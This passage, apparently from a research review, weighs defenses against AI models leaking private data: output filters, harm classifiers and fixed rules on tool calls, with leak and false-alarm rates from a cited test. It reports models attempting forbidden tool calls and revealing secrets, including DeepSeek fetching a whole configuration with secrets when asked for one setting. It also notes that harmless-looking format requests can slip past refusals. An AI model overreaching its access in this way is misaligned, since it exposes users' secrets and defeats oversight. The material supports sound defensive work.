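El Yadini concludes that only filtering the output reliably prevents the disclosure. The assistant had instructions to refuse certain questions, but a request for a data format doesn't look like one of them. A filter checks the reply for the internal data itself, so it doesn't matter how the user prompted for it. The same argument applies to prefill and closed lists, where an ordinary-looking request may produce a harmful reply.

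Providers already run checks of this kind. OpenAI's documentation describes a filter that stops JSON output partway through if restricted content appears in it. Claude Opus 5.5 comes with safety classifiers, separate models that each check for a particular kind of harm. One covers biology and another covers cybersecurity. When a classifier blocks a request, a developer can have the service automatically retry it on another model.

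The test by Cartagena and Teixeira provides some evidence on how well such checks work, although it used fixed rules instead of a classifier. In a third of the runs, the rules blocked forbidden tool calls and removed private details from whatever the tools returned. With the neutral prompt, the rules reduced the share of runs that revealed private data by between 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7. The rules had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the test could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points.

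Blocking still let many leaks through. With the neutral prompt, GLM-4.7 revealed private data in 57% of its runs, averaged over runs with and without blocking. Blocking was used in one third of the runs, so a 31-point reduction implies a rate of about 67% without it and 36% with it. Some private details must have reached the model through calls that the rules allowed, or in a form that the rules didn't recognize.

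The test also can't show which harmful calls the rules didn't cover, because the same rules defined what counted as forbidden. Cartagena and Teixeira also point out that a series of calls can be harmful even when each one looks harmless, so a check that examines one call at a time will miss it.

The false-alarm test used legitimate requests, and the rules flagged 147 of 3,887 runs, or 3.8%. DeepSeek accounted for 92 of these and Claude for none. The rate rose from 1.8% with the neutral prompt to 7.7% with a prompt urging the models to use tools, so the false-alarm rate depends on the model and the prompt as well as the rules. Some of the alarms were arguably correct. In one case, a user asked for a single setting, and DeepSeek looked it up and then requested the entire configuration, including secrets.

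When most requests are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 requests lead to a harmful reply, and that a check catches 90 of those. If it also flags 3.8% of the other 99,900, it will raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 43 will be real. The 100 and the 90 are invented, but only a small share of alarms would be real for any product with few harmful requests. A developer might accept this if an alarm only sends the reply to a second, more careful check, but much less readily if every alarm blocks a paying customer.

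Checks also take time and money. Fixed rules need little computation, whereas a classifier model has to read every reply. With Claude Opus 5.5, a declined request counts toward the developer's usage limits, and Anthropic may charge for it even if the model produced no output, depending on the type of refusal. OpenAI lets an application save time by using each field of a record as soon as the model has written it, but the application then can't check the whole record first. A developer may be able to withdraw a bad reply from a screen a moment after it appears, but a check on a tool call that sends an email or deletes a file has to finish before the program acts.
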